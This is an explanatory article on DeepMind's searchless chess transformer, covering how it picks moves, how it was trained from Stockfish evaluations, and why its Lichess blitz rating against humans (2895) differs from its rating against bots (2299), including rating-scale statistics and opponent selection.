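# Searchless chess transformers: playing strength against humans and against engines

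## Chess engines, searchless networks and ratings

A searchless chess transformer is a neural network that picks its move by evaluating the current position directly, without exploring sequences of future moves. It uses the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, but takes a chess position as input instead of text. Conventional chess programs examine thousands or millions of possible continuations before each move, and this search has been the basis of strong computer chess since the field began.

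The best-known searchless network comes from Google DeepMind. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of about 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reproduce the move evaluations of Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. The network then played blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game, on the free chess website Lichess. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans only, but 2299 against a field made up almost entirely of bots, which are Lichess accounts run by programs. The first rating is at grandmaster level, while the second, 596 points lower, would suit a good club player.

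There are three possible explanations for the 596-point gap between the network's ratings against humans and against bots, and more than one may be true. Because the network does no explicit calculation, it may overlook short tactical sequences that other programs find and most humans miss. It may also have weaknesses that only some opponents exploit, such as a tendency to dawdle in won positions, which doesn't matter if a human resigns but may turn a win into a draw if a bot plays on. Or the two ratings may not share a scale, in which case some of the gap doesn't reflect a difference in play. Ruoss and colleagues suggested a version of each explanation but did not pursue the question, since their main claims did not depend on it.

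### How a search engine chooses a move

A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, and each allows about 30 replies, so one move by each side leads to about 900 positions and two moves by each side to about 810,000. Programmers picture these continuations as a tree, with the current position at the root and the last positions examined as the leaves. The engine gives each leaf a number that estimates who stands better there, then works back towards the root. At each position along the way, it takes the highest number among the branches if it is the engine's turn and the lowest if it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will also choose well. The value of a move is therefore the estimate at the leaf that both sides reach by playing their best moves within the tree.

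Suppose a queen can capture a pawn, but the opponent has a reply that traps the queen. Counting the pieces right after the capture shows a gain of one pawn. When the engine searches further, the lines containing that reply end in leaves where the queen is lost. Their low scores pass back up the tree, and the engine rejects the capture. Trapping the queen here is a tactical refutation, which is a short forcing sequence that shows a move to be a mistake.

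No engine can search every branch, so the two main families of engine reduce the search in different ways. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. Suppose it has found that move A keeps an advantage of half a pawn. If the first reply it tries against move B leaves it a pawn down, it can drop B without checking the other replies, because the opponent already has one that makes B worse than A. Skipping those replies never changes the result of the search, and with the moves examined in the ideal order, it cuts the 810,000 leaves of the example to 1,799. Stockfish also uses hand-designed rules to skip lines that merely look unpromising, which lets it search deeper at a small risk of missing something important. It evaluates the positions at the leaves with a small neural network built for speed.

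Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the method of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero and of Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modelled on it. Here a larger and slower network returns two things for a position: a value, which estimates the likely result, and a policy, which gives each legal move a probability and so marks the moves worth examining first. The search repeatedly walks down from the root. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest total of

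Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the move's policy probability, N is the number of earlier visits to the position, n is the number of those visits that tried this move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When a walk arrives at a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result enters the averages of all the moves along the path. After a fixed number of walks (400 in DeepMind's tests of Leela and AlphaZero) the program plays the move it has visited most. A refutation three moves deep drags down the average of the move that allowed it, and later walks go elsewhere.

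Without a search tree, a program can use the network to choose moves in two ways. In policy play, the network evaluates the position once and the program plays the move with the highest probability. In value play, the network evaluates every legal move, or the position each one leads to, and the program plays the move with the best score. DeepMind's 270M-parameter network uses value play. This counts as "searchless" in the usual sense because the program doesn't examine the opponent's replies, although one could call it a search one move deep.

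A searchless network has no later step to correct a mistaken evaluation. If it rates a queen's capture of a pawn too highly, it plays the move, because it doesn't check the reply that traps the queen. More time generally improves a search engine's play but doesn't change a searchless network's evaluation.

Stockfish used search to produce the training data, spending up to 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion moves. The network then learned to reproduce the results, a process called distillation. "Amortized planning" in the DeepMind title refers to doing this calculation once, in training, and drawing on it in every game afterwards. The network can retain some tactical foresight this way, so it may well avoid the trapped queen, but it can't search ahead to make sure.

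### What an Elo difference predicts

Chess ratings descend from a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Its central formula turns the difference between two ratings into a forecast:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and the score is the average points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal ratings give a score of 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

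For the network's two ratings, D is 596, so the exponent is −1.49, ten to that power is about 0.032, and the expected score is about 0.97. If both ratings were on one scale, a player with the network's rating against humans would score about 97 points in 100 games against a player with its rating against bots. If the network played a human and a bot, each rated 2597, halfway between its own two ratings, its expected score would be 85% against the human, based on its human-only rating, and 15% against the bot, based on its other rating.

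After each game, the basic Elo system adds K × (actual score − expected score) to a player's rating, where K is a constant that sets the size of the adjustment. With K at 20, a player rated 596 points above an opponent gains about 0.6 points for a win and loses about 9.4 for a draw, so one draw cancels about fifteen wins. A strong player who fails to convert winning positions against weak opponents therefore loses many rating points.

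A rating estimate is also less reliable when a player wins almost every game, because it depends on a handful of draws and losses. Under the formula, a score of 97% implies a lead of about 600 rating points and a score of 99% a lead of about 800, so scoring two more points in a hundred games raises the estimate by nearly 200.

The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe each player's strength. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A must be 400 above C. Such a system cannot represent non-transitive results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The second of the three explanations for the network's gap relies on something similar.

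Lichess uses Glicko-2, a system by the statistician Mark Glickman that descends from Elo's. Besides a rating, it stores a rating deviation and a volatility for each player. The deviation measures how uncertain the rating is. It starts high for a new account, shrinks as the player completes games and grows again when they stop playing. The volatility measures how erratic the player's results have been. The more uncertain a rating is, the more each result changes it, and results against opponents with uncertain ratings count for less. For two players with settled ratings, the forecast is close to Elo's, so the 97% still applies to the gap. The deviation measures only uncertainty within the system, so it doesn't show whether the opponents' ratings are too high or too low as a group.

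### Engine lists and their scales

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list would leave all its forecasts unchanged. The general level of a list is therefore a convention, set by whoever started it and by the players who have joined since.

Ratings from engine-testing lists cannot be compared directly with Lichess ratings, though the strongest engines' numbers look far higher. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives April 2026 ratings from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project that plays engines against one another. At 40 moves in 15 minutes, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444. Stockfish was still at about 3650 in November. The same passage cites the DeepMind network's rating of 2895, but the difference of some 750 points from Stockfish doesn't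 measure the gap in strength, because the 2895 comes from games against humans on a website and the 3652 from games between engines on test machines. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish 16 on Lichess themselves, with 1.5 seconds per move, and it was rated 2940 against bots. The older version and shorter thinking time must explain part of the roughly 700-point difference between that rating and the CCRL figure, but the size of that part can't be worked out from the two ratings alone.

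Ratings differ even between CCRL's own lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, posted standings for two variants that shuffle the pieces in the starting position. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on the Fischer Random chess list and 3829 on the Chess324 list. The variants are different games, but it would be odd to conclude that the program is 264 points better at one of them, because each rating is relative to the other engines on that list.

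Hardware also affects engine ratings. In February 2026 the chess programmer Ed Schröder played 3,000 games between Stockfish 18 and Leela for his private rating list. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, he reported that Stockfish scored 50.7%, and the updated list had Leela at 3810.5 and Stockfish at 3806.2. CCRL's margin of 208 points would have predicted about 77% for Stockfish. Other forum members complained that Leela had a graphics card worth over €1,000 while Stockfish ran on a single processor core. Schröder answered that nobody would agree on a fair configuration, which is probably right. The stated errors of about three points on each rating cover chance variation under one set of conditions, but not how the result would change under another.

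Rating differences measured under the same conditions are more reliable than absolute ratings. The Stockfish team's September 2026 release note for version 19 reports a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. By Elo's formula, a 44-point gain gives an expected score of 56% against the older version. Readers can accept that result without knowing what a rating of 3650 means.

### Lichess blitz and the grandmaster title

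To earn the grandmaster title from FIDE, the international chess federation, a player must reach a FIDE rating of 2500 in slow, hours-long games over the board and perform at about the 2600 level in several tournaments against strong opponents. Online blitz does not count towards either requirement, so "grandmaster level" on Lichess is a comparison with the Lichess ratings of people who hold the title.

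By that comparison, 2895 is very high. Most grandmasters who play blitz on the site seem to be rated between 2600 and 2800, and players with the lower titles of international master and FIDE master seldom exceed 2800. These figures are regular players' impressions rather than a systematic count, but they agree well enough that a human with a stable rating near 2900 would almost certainly be a grandmaster, and a strong one at blitz.

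Lichess and FIDE ratings differ because the players are different, Lichess games are faster, and the two systems start newcomers and update ratings by different rules. A common rule of thumb puts a Lichess rating 200 to 300 points above the FIDE rating of an equally skilled player. By that rule, 2299 on Lichess would be roughly 2000 to 2100 in FIDE terms, the level of a strong club player well short of any master title, and 2895 would be around 2600 to 2700. The rule becomes unreliable near the top, where players have few equals to play and gain points mostly from weaker opponents. Magnus Carlsen's best Lichess rating is about 500 points above his best FIDE rating, and the same gap would put 2895 at about 2395 in FIDE terms, below the 2500 required for the grandmaster title. Ruoss and colleagues claim grandmaster-level play only in games against humans.

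## How DeepMind's network picks moves and how its two ratings were measured

Ruoss and colleagues ran two copies of the network on Lichess. One accepted games only from humans and was rated 2895, while the other also played bots and was rated 2299. Both copies chose their moves in the same way, so the 596-point difference must come from the opponents, from the way Lichess turned the results into ratings, or from chance.

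### Labelling 15 billion moves

Ruoss and colleagues built the training data from 10 million Lichess games played in February 2023, most of them between humans of widely varying strength. They took every position and dropped the duplicates, which left about 530 million. The games only supplied realistic positions. The network never learned from the players' moves, so their mistakes did no harm.

Stockfish 16 then evaluated every legal move in every position, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. With about 29 legal moves per position, this produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish nearly 24 years. Each evaluation is an action-value, an estimate of the chance of winning after a given move in a given position. The engine that supplies the evaluations is known as the oracle. Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, estimates that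 Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds on a four-core processor, so each evaluation summarizes a fairly large search in one number.

When the team removed duplicate positions from the training data, the share of test positions in which a small network chose Stockfish's best move rose from 48% to 63%. Opening positions recur in thousands of games, so a network trained with the duplicates left in spends much of its training on openings.

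Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted them to win percentages with a formula that Lichess uses in its game analysis:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position gives 50%, a one-pawn advantage 59%, three pawns 75% and ten pawns 97.5%. This curve is Elo's formula in different units, so a one-pawn advantage raises the forecast as much as a 64-point rating lead does.

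The constant in the formula comes from human games. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) describes fitting the curve to 75,000 data points from June 2022, using only games of eight minutes or longer in which both players were rated at least 2300. A label of 75% therefore means roughly that a strong human would score 75% from that position against an equal opponent. A strong engine with a three-pawn advantage would score much higher. The conversion never changes which move Stockfish ranks highest, because a higher evaluation always gives a higher percentage, but it compresses large advantages. Going from level to one pawn ahead adds nine percentage points, while going from ten pawns ahead to eleven adds less than one.

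### From a forecast to a move

The network's input is 77 characters describing the position, followed by a code for one candidate move. The characters give the location of every piece, the side to move, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. They don't include earlier positions in the game, so the network can't detect draws by repetition.

Ruoss and colleagues divided the win percentage scale from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide, and trained the network to output a probability that Stockfish's figure falls into each bin. The penalty for each training example was the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct bin. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%, so confident errors are penalized heavily. The first version of the paper gives the length of training as 10 million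 steps in one place and 20 million in another, so the network saw each example an average of either 2.7 or 5.4 times.

The squeezing makes the bins much finer in close positions than in won ones. One bin covers about 8 centipawns near equality but almost a whole pawn at ten pawns ahead. The top bin holds every advantage beyond about 13 pawns and every forced checkmate, so training gave the network no way to distinguish a quick win from a slow one.

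The program runs the network once for every legal move. It calculates each move's expected value by multiplying each bin's win percentage by its probability and adding up the 128 results, then plays the move with the highest value.

Suppose White can capture a pawn with the queen, put a rook on an open file or retreat the queen. The capture is a mistake because Black can then trap the queen, leaving White nearly four pawns behind. The table uses invented figures and reduces each forecast to one or two bins.

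| Move | Stockfish's evaluation (centipawns) | Win percentage | Correct bin | Network's forecast | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | −376 | 20% | 26th | 75% chance of 70, 25% chance of 20 | 57.5% |
| Rook to open file | +110 | 60% | 77th | 90% chance of 60, 10% chance of 50 | 59% |
| Queen retreats | +22 | 52% | 67th | certain of 52 | 52% |

Stockfish's figures are included for comparison, and the network has no access to them during a game. The network forecasts a 75% chance that the capture is the best move on the board and a 25% chance that it is a blunder. The risk of a blunder lowers the capture's expected value to 57.5%, so the program moves the rook instead. If the forecast chance of a blunder had been 20%, the capture's expected value would have been 60% and the program would have played it, so a small error in the forecast can lead to the loss of a queen.

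Ruoss and colleagues tested the network on positions from 1,000 games played in March 2023. Its choice matched Stockfish's best move in 69.4% of the positions. About 15% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the opening, so this figure slightly overstates the network's accuracy. Its ranking of all the legal moves in a position matched Stockfish's less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, the network put about 65% of all pairs of moves in the same order as Stockfish. Neither the match rate nor the correlation measures how bad the disagreements were. For example, the match rate counts an equally good alternative as a miss, just as it does a move that loses the queen.

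### The dispute over one-step search

Value play scores every legal move before choosing one, so a chess programmer could fairly call it a search to depth one. DeepMind's researchers have used similar words. For comparison, they ran AlphaZero's value network without its usual tree search, and the first version of their paper describes this as "a search limited to depth 1", although its main table lists the result among the programs that don't search. The team's public code, Google DeepMind's *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), also includes a version of Leela labeled "depth_1", alongside a policy-only version and one with a full search.

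Besides the main network, Ruoss and colleagues trained a state-value variant, which estimates the chances of the side to move from the position alone. To choose a move with this variant, the program makes each legal move on an internal board, evaluates the resulting position and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The researchers conceded that this "may be considered a version of 1-step search" and stopped describing the variant as playing "without search". They kept that description for the main, action-value network, which receives the current position and a candidate move but not the resulting position.

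That is a real difference in what the network has to learn, since the action-value network must work out for itself what the move does to the board. It makes little difference to playing strength, though. The team trained small networks of both kinds, along with a third that learned only to name Stockfish's best move, on 40 million examples each and had them play one another. The action-value network finished 252 points above the third network and the state-value network 264 points above it, a difference well within the margin of error. (With the same number of games instead of the same number of examples, the action-value network came out far ahead of the state-value one, because each position yields about 29 action-values and only one state-value.)

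The third network is the only one of these that chooses its move in a single evaluation. Its deficit of about 250 points may come partly from giving up the one-step search, but some of it is probably due to its training data, which recorded only which move was best and not by how much. The team suspects that richer labels would close most of the gap. Evaluating each move separately still did better in other comparisons. In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaZero's value network finished 233 points above its policy network. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the advantage of value play at about 150 points on chess puzzles, though value play is slower.

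Evaluating every move adds roughly 150 to 250 rating points over choosing a move without evaluating each one, and this method could reasonably be called a search. It cannot explain the gap between the two Lichess ratings, because the network chose its moves this way against both humans and bots.

Goldberg objects to the "without search" claim on different grounds. He points out that producing the labels took a great deal of search, as the paper admits, and that the program uses Stockfish in some overwhelmingly won positions, so some search also takes place during the games.

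### Two runs on Lichess and a tournament

For the human rating, the bot refused games with other bots and played 174 games against people. For the other rating, it accepted games from both humans and bots and played 228. Humans on Lichess seldom challenge bots, and they played less than 4.5% of these games, or about ten at most. The paper's label "vs. Bots" is therefore slightly inaccurate, but ten games could not have changed the rating much.

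A program that always plays its top choice would repeat the same game against an opponent who also repeated their moves. To prevent this, the team added randomness to the first five moves of every game. A move with an expected value one percentage point below the best was about a seventh as likely to be played as the best move, and clearly worse moves had almost no chance. From the sixth move on, the network always played its top choice. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent who played it many times might learn to exploit this predictability.

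Separately from Lichess, the team held a tournament among its own networks and several other programs, with 400 games for every pair, and computed ratings from the results with a program called BayesElo. The table below comes from the first version of the paper, published in February 2024, and includes the number of games behind each Lichess rating. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that can play chess from a written list of moves, did not take part in the tournament.

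| Program | Tree search | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz, mostly bots | Lichess blitz, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M network | no | 2007 ± 15 | 2054 (553 games) | – |
| 136M network | no | 2224 ± 14 | 2156 (169 games) | – |
| 270M network | no | 2299 ± 14 | 2299 (228 games) | 2895 (174 games) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | no | – | 1755 (181 games) | – |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 1620 ± 22 | – | – |
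| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1853 ± 16 | – | – |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2502 ± 15 | – | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the oracle) | yes | 2706 ± 20 | 2713 (30 games) | – |

The final version keeps the 270M network's two Lichess ratings but enlarges the tournament from 8,400 games to about 22,000. It adds three forms of Leela and the version of Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move. The oracle uses about the same total time but divides it equally among all legal moves, even hopeless ones. BayesElo fits all the tournament ratings together, so these ratings, unlike the Lichess ones, depend on which programs take part.

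The final version also reports that the 9M network was rated 1539 against bots at Fischer Random chess, compared with 2054 at ordinary chess. The two variants have separate ratings, so the 515-point difference is not an exact measure of lost strength, but it suggests that the network depends heavily on positions like those in its training data.

The team set the overall level of the tournament ratings by giving the 270M network its Lichess rating from the "vs. Bots" run, 2299, so the tournament rating doesn't independently confirm the Lichess one. If they had used the network's rating against humans instead, the same games would have put the network at 2895, the oracle at 3302 and the full AlphaZero at 3098.

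The differences between programs can be checked because the Lichess games and the tournament measured them independently. The 9M network was 292 points below the 270M network in the tournament and 245 below it on Lichess. The 136M network was 75 points below the 270M network in the tournament and 143 below it on Lichess, while the oracle was 407 above it in the tournament and 414 above it on Lichess. Chance could explain discrepancies of this size, particularly for the oracle, which played only 30 games on Lichess. The two settings roughly agree on how the 270M network compares with other programs, so its 2299 rating is unlikely to be due to chance in one run.

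The network's rating against humans, 2895, is 182 points above the Lichess rating of the oracle that labelled its training data. If both ratings were on the same scale, the network would score about 74% against the oracle, but the tournament ratings imply a score of about 9%. Either the human rating is on a different scale from the bot ratings, or the network does much better against people than its results against programs suggest.

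Rating a second program in both ways could have separated these possibilities. If the oracle had also played only humans and its rating had risen by 600 points, the gap would look like a feature of Lichess that affects any strong bot. If it had gained only 100 points, most of the gap would be specific to the network. But Ruoss and colleagues rated only the 270M network against humans.

### How much of the gap chance could explain

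The paper gives error margins for the tournament ratings but none for the Lichess ratings. It is possible to estimate them from the number of games. If a player's expected score is s and there are no draws, the score over n games has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). Elo's formula turns an error in the score into an error in the rating, and the result is

standard error of the rating ≈ 173.7 / √(n × s × (1 − s))

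For an even score over 174 games, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, or 26 rating points. A margin of twice that, about 52 points, should cover the true value 95% of the time. At a score of 90%, the score varies less, but each percentage point is worth nearly three times as many rating points, so the margin is wider.

| Average score | Margin for 174 games (humans) | Margin for 228 games (mostly bots) | Margin for the difference |
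|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ± 52 | ± 45 | ± 69 |
| 90% | ± 86 | ± 75 | ± 114 |

Draws would make these margins smaller, because a draw is closer to the average than a win or a loss. The 596-point gap is more than five times the larger margin for the difference and about ten times the corresponding standard error.

The network may well have scored more than 90% against humans, which would make its rating against them less certain. At 99%, it would have dropped fewer than two points in 174 games, and the standard error of that rating would be about 130 Elo points. The formula is only approximate for scores this extreme. Even so, if the network scored 90% against engines, the gap between the two ratings would still be more than four standard errors.

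Lichess also updates a rating after each game, which gives recent results more weight, so the final rating has a larger error than the table shows. But even if this doubled the errors in the 90% row, the gap would be about five standard errors. Chance could account for some tens of points of the 596-point gap, or perhaps one or two hundred if the network won nearly every game against humans, but it could not plausibly produce the whole gap.

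### What the paper doesn't report

Ruoss and colleagues don't report the opponents' ratings, the rating deviations, or the numbers of wins, draws and losses for either Lichess run. The public code comes with the training data, the trained networks and a script that anyone can use to repeat the tournament, but not the Lichess games. The paper includes seven games, which the team chose to illustrate the network's style.

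Members of the team gave some of the missing information in comments on the blog post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, which had questioned the human rating. They said that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, who ranged from beginners to grandmasters. The blogger accepted this and added a correction to the post. The paper reports only 174 games, so the 365 must include games that the published count leaves out.

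Two losses in 365 games is an impressive record, but what it implies about the opponents' strength depends heavily on the number of draws, which is missing. With no draws, the bot's score would be 99.5%, which by Elo's formula is what a player rated 2895 should achieve against opponents averaging about 1990. With 18 draws, the score would be 97% and the implied average about 2290. With 36 draws, the average rises to about 2400. The record is therefore compatible with a field of good club players or a considerably stronger one. The 6–0 result is better evidence of strength against a grandmaster, though six games against one person can't support a precise rating.

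The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler had similar doubts when the paper appeared. In *The Google Searchless chess engine* (2024), he asked what sort of players the humans were and whether the games had increments (seconds added to a player's clock after each move). Judging by the published games, he thought the opponents were "not that strong", or perhaps having a bad day.

Sadler had earlier played 101 games against Leela restricted to a single network evaluation per move, and scored 78%. From this he estimated that version's strength at roughly 2450 to 2550 on the over-the-board scale, though he called the estimate unreliable. He guessed, from the few games he had seen, that DeepMind's network was about as strong. His comparison supports the view that a searchless network can play close to grandmaster level against a human, but the rating estimate comes from one opponent's games against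 a different network.

The human opponents on Lichess also selected themselves. According to the same blog post, the site's ordinary matchmaking never pairs people with bots, so everyone who played the network had challenged it from the list of online bots. They may differ from other players with the same rating, but nobody outside the team can check this without their names or ratings.

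## Whether ratings earned against humans and against bots share a scale

The 596-point gap between the network's ratings against humans and against bots may come from a mismatch between the two scales. Ruoss and colleagues pointed out that most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups are hard to compare and their ratings "may be miscalibrated". If so, any program, with or without search, would gain points by switching from bot opponents to human ones.

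### Two pools and an unknown constant

A rating pool is a set of players whose ratings come from games among themselves. Elo's formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model. *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) notes that adding the same constant to every player's strength in this model does not change its forecasts. The overall level of a pool's ratings is therefore a convention, as it is for an engine list. This causes no problem within a single pool, but two pools that never play each other need separate conventions, and no game results connect them.

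Suppose three humans, Ana, Ben and Carl, have played one another many times, and so have three bots, X, Y and Z. In each group, the strongest player scores 76% against the middle one, who scores 76% against the weakest. The table shows the humans' ratings and two possible sets of ratings for the bots.

| | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Ana 2200 | Ben 2000 | Carl 1800 |
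| Bots, version 1 | X 2200 | Y 2000 | Z 1800 |
| Bots, version 2 | X 2800 | Y 2600 | Z 2400 |

Both versions give the same forecast for every game between bots. Now suppose Ben plays Y once and Y wins. This result had a 50% chance under version 1 and a 97% chance under version 2, so it supports version 2 by about two to one. Placing Y's pool another thousand points higher would fit the result slightly better, and so would every further increase, which makes the best-fitting distance between the pools infinite.

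*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the condition for keeping ratings finite. However one divides the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. That condition fails here because no human has beaten a bot. According to *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), a single player who wins every game can also have a rating that grows without limit.

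If Ben and Y had drawn, the best estimate would be that they are equal, as in version 1. But if a draw counts as half a win and half a loss, version 2 would still fit the result about a third as well as version 1. Even ten linking games would leave the estimate imprecise. If Y scored nine points out of ten against Ben, Y's estimated rating would be 382 points higher than Ben's, plus or minus some 370 points.

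Systems that update after every game, such as Elo's and Glicko-2, never produce infinite ratings, but they don't remove the problem. With K at 20, Y's win over Ben raises Y by 10 points and lowers Ben by 10. The ratings of X and Z don't change until they next play Y. The gap between the pools therefore depends mainly on the players' starting ratings. In the basic Elo system, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating of a closed pool never changes. If three superb engines played only each other, three beginners did the same, and all six started at 2000, each group would still average 2000 after a million games.

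Nobody can tell from the ratings inside such a pool that anything is wrong. Kenneth Regan, who studies chess ratings, writes in the University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702 Week 3* that if one part of the world is underrated by 200 points, its ratings still work soundly as long as it stays isolated. Engine programmers have long faced the same difficulty. In *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program that learned from its own games, Matthew Lai wrote that computers and humans with official ratings had played too few games against each other to establish how the two pools relate.

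### How Lichess connects bots to humans

Humans and bots play each other on Lichess, so their rating pools are not completely separate, but the site's rules keep these games infrequent. According to *Welcome Lichess Bots*, the post that introduced bot accounts, bots can send and accept challenges but can't enter tournaments, appear on leaderboards or use matchmaking. Humans who play rated games against bots gain or lose only half the usual points.

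Lichess wanted people to risk rating points against bots because, when it had earlier tried to rate the site's built-in computer levels, humans had no points at stake and didn't play seriously. The site also expected bots to make up less than 0.1% of new accounts, too few to visibly affect the overall distribution of ratings. That reassures human players about their own ratings, but it doesn't keep the bots' ratings comparable to theirs.

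Many games between humans and bots don't affect ratings. Kaufman (2021), in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, asked a computer chess forum how bot ratings on Lichess compare with human ones. The programmer Amanj Sherwany answered that humans usually play bots only in casual games, which are unrated.

DeepMind's bot run included at most about ten games against humans. Suppose the network's true rating on the human scale was 2895 but its account was rated 2299, and it played ten humans rated 2000. A 2299 player would be expected to score 85%, but the network would score over 99%. With a K-factor of 20, those results would raise its rating by about 29 points, and the other 218 games would soon pull it back towards the bots' level. So the network's games against humans could not have put its 2299 rating on the human scale. The connection had to come through its bot opponents, some of which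 had played humans or played other bots that had.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also relies on this loose connection between bot and human ratings. It reports that a different chess transformer had a Lichess blitz rating of 1493 after 55 games, about seven of them against humans, and concludes that this network is better than 51% of the players on Lichess. Nearly all of those players are human, so the comparison works only if a rating of 1493 earned mostly against bots represents the same strength as one earned against people.

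Some bot owners seem to regard ratings earned against humans as different from ratings earned against bots. The *Leaderboard of BOTs*, a Lichess team that ranks bots, excludes any bot that plays only humans, which would rule out the copy of DeepMind's network with the 2895 rating.

### A joint calculation for the whole site

Ruoss and colleagues cite a blog post to support their suggestion that the pools are miscalibrated. In *Exact Ratings for Everyone on Lichess*, Zabulionis (2023) calculated everyone's rating at once from the November 2023 games, using a program called Ordo that finds the ratings that best fit the results. This method doesn't use players' previous ratings, and every rated game between a human and a bot helps determine the gap between the two groups. The new blitz ratings correctly predicted the winner in 59.5% of decisive games, compared with 58.4% for Lichess's own ratings.

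In the new ratings, the best bots were far above the best humans. LermerBot led the blitz list at 3954, while the highest-placed grandmaster was 84th with 3268. On Lichess itself, the top bots and the top humans had roughly the same ratings, and Zabulionis concluded that the site's bots are "very underrated". In a graph of the new ratings against the old ones, the strongest bots form a separate cluster, with weaker bots spread between them and the main body of players. He believes the weaker bots win points from humans and then lose them to the stronger bots, so the points reach the strongest bots only slowly.

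At the top of the bot pool, the mismatch was therefore close to 700 points, more than the gap between the network's ratings. That figure doesn't apply directly to the network, because a bot rated 2299 is well below the top cluster and may be less underrated. Zabulionis also gave no margins of error and included players with as few as ten games. He warned that some of the leaders had been lucky or had played unusual opponents. The direction of the mismatch is hard to doubt, but its size at the network's level is uncertain.

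Lichess publishes its rated games every month, so the same calculation could put both copies of DeepMind's network on one scale if the names of the two accounts were known. Arjun Panickssery, who wrote *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, asked the team for the network's profile or game history, but nobody in the discussion supplied either.

### The people who challenge bots

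In his LessWrong post, Panickssery was more suspicious of the human rating than of the bot rating. He said he had no good explanation for why anyone would be very interested in challenging random bots, and thought those who did were probably very unlike ordinary players. He also noted that DeepMind had asked players of about national master strength (FIDE ratings around 2150) to comment on the network's games, but had not measured its results against them.

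The DeepMind team's unpublished results, including the 6–0 win against a grandmaster, changed Panickssery's mind. One member of the team said such games were difficult to publish because there were legal obstacles, titled players dislike losing in public, and a meaningful result needs a great many games. Another reader suggested testing the network against strong humans in slow games and against conventional chess programs of roughly grandmaster strength.

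The 6–0 result is strong evidence that 2299 is too low as a measure of strength against people, though it provides little evidence about whether 2895 is exactly right. Suppose the grandmaster had a Lichess rating of 2600, at the lower end of the usual range. A player whose true rating against humans was 2299 would have an expected score of 15% per game, and the chance of six straight wins would be at most about one in 90,000. For a player rated 2895, that chance could be as high as one in three. Even if the team had picked the best of a hundred such matches, 2299 would fit the result very poorly.

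An unusual set of opponents distorts a bot's rating only if they play better or worse against it than their own ratings predict, because the system already takes those ratings into account. One of the DeepMind researchers said that many of the network's 1500-rated opponents were much stronger players using secondary accounts, known as smurfs. With a K-factor of 20, a bot rated 2895 gains less than 0.01 points for beating an account rated 1500 but loses nearly 10 for a draw, even if the person behind the account plays at 2300. Smurfs therefore pull the bot's rating down, which would mean that 2895 is too low.

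Humans who cheat have the same effect. In Kaufman's discussion, another forum member checked the opponents of two bots that played almost entirely against people: MiniHuman, a small Leela-style network with a shallow search, and Nezh-BOT, a privately developed search engine with an aggressive style. Lichess had marked 24 of MiniHuman's 141 opponents and 16 of Nezh-BOT's 264 for violating its terms of service. Some of them may not have used an engine. Lichess refunds points lost to offenders it catches, so the remaining distortion comes from those it misses.

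Half-hearted play by humans would have the opposite effect, making the bot's rating too high. One commenter on Panickssery's post thought some people prefer bots because losing to a machine is less upsetting. Players who don't mind losing may not try as hard. Lichess's failed experiment with its built-in levels shows that this can matter, although people had no points at stake in those games, whereas they have half the usual number at stake against bots. Nobody has measured the size of the effect in rated games.

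Most human challengers are also far weaker than a bot rated around 2900. In December 2021, Nezh-BOT was rated 2911 and had a blitz record of 1,839 wins, 11 draws and 11 losses. By Elo's formula, a 2911-rated player would achieve that score against opponents averaging about 2090. Of the 165 human opponents rated 2000 or more whom Lichess had not marked, only 12 were rated 2600 or above. DeepMind's bot lost two of 365 games, which suggests that its opponents were similarly weak.

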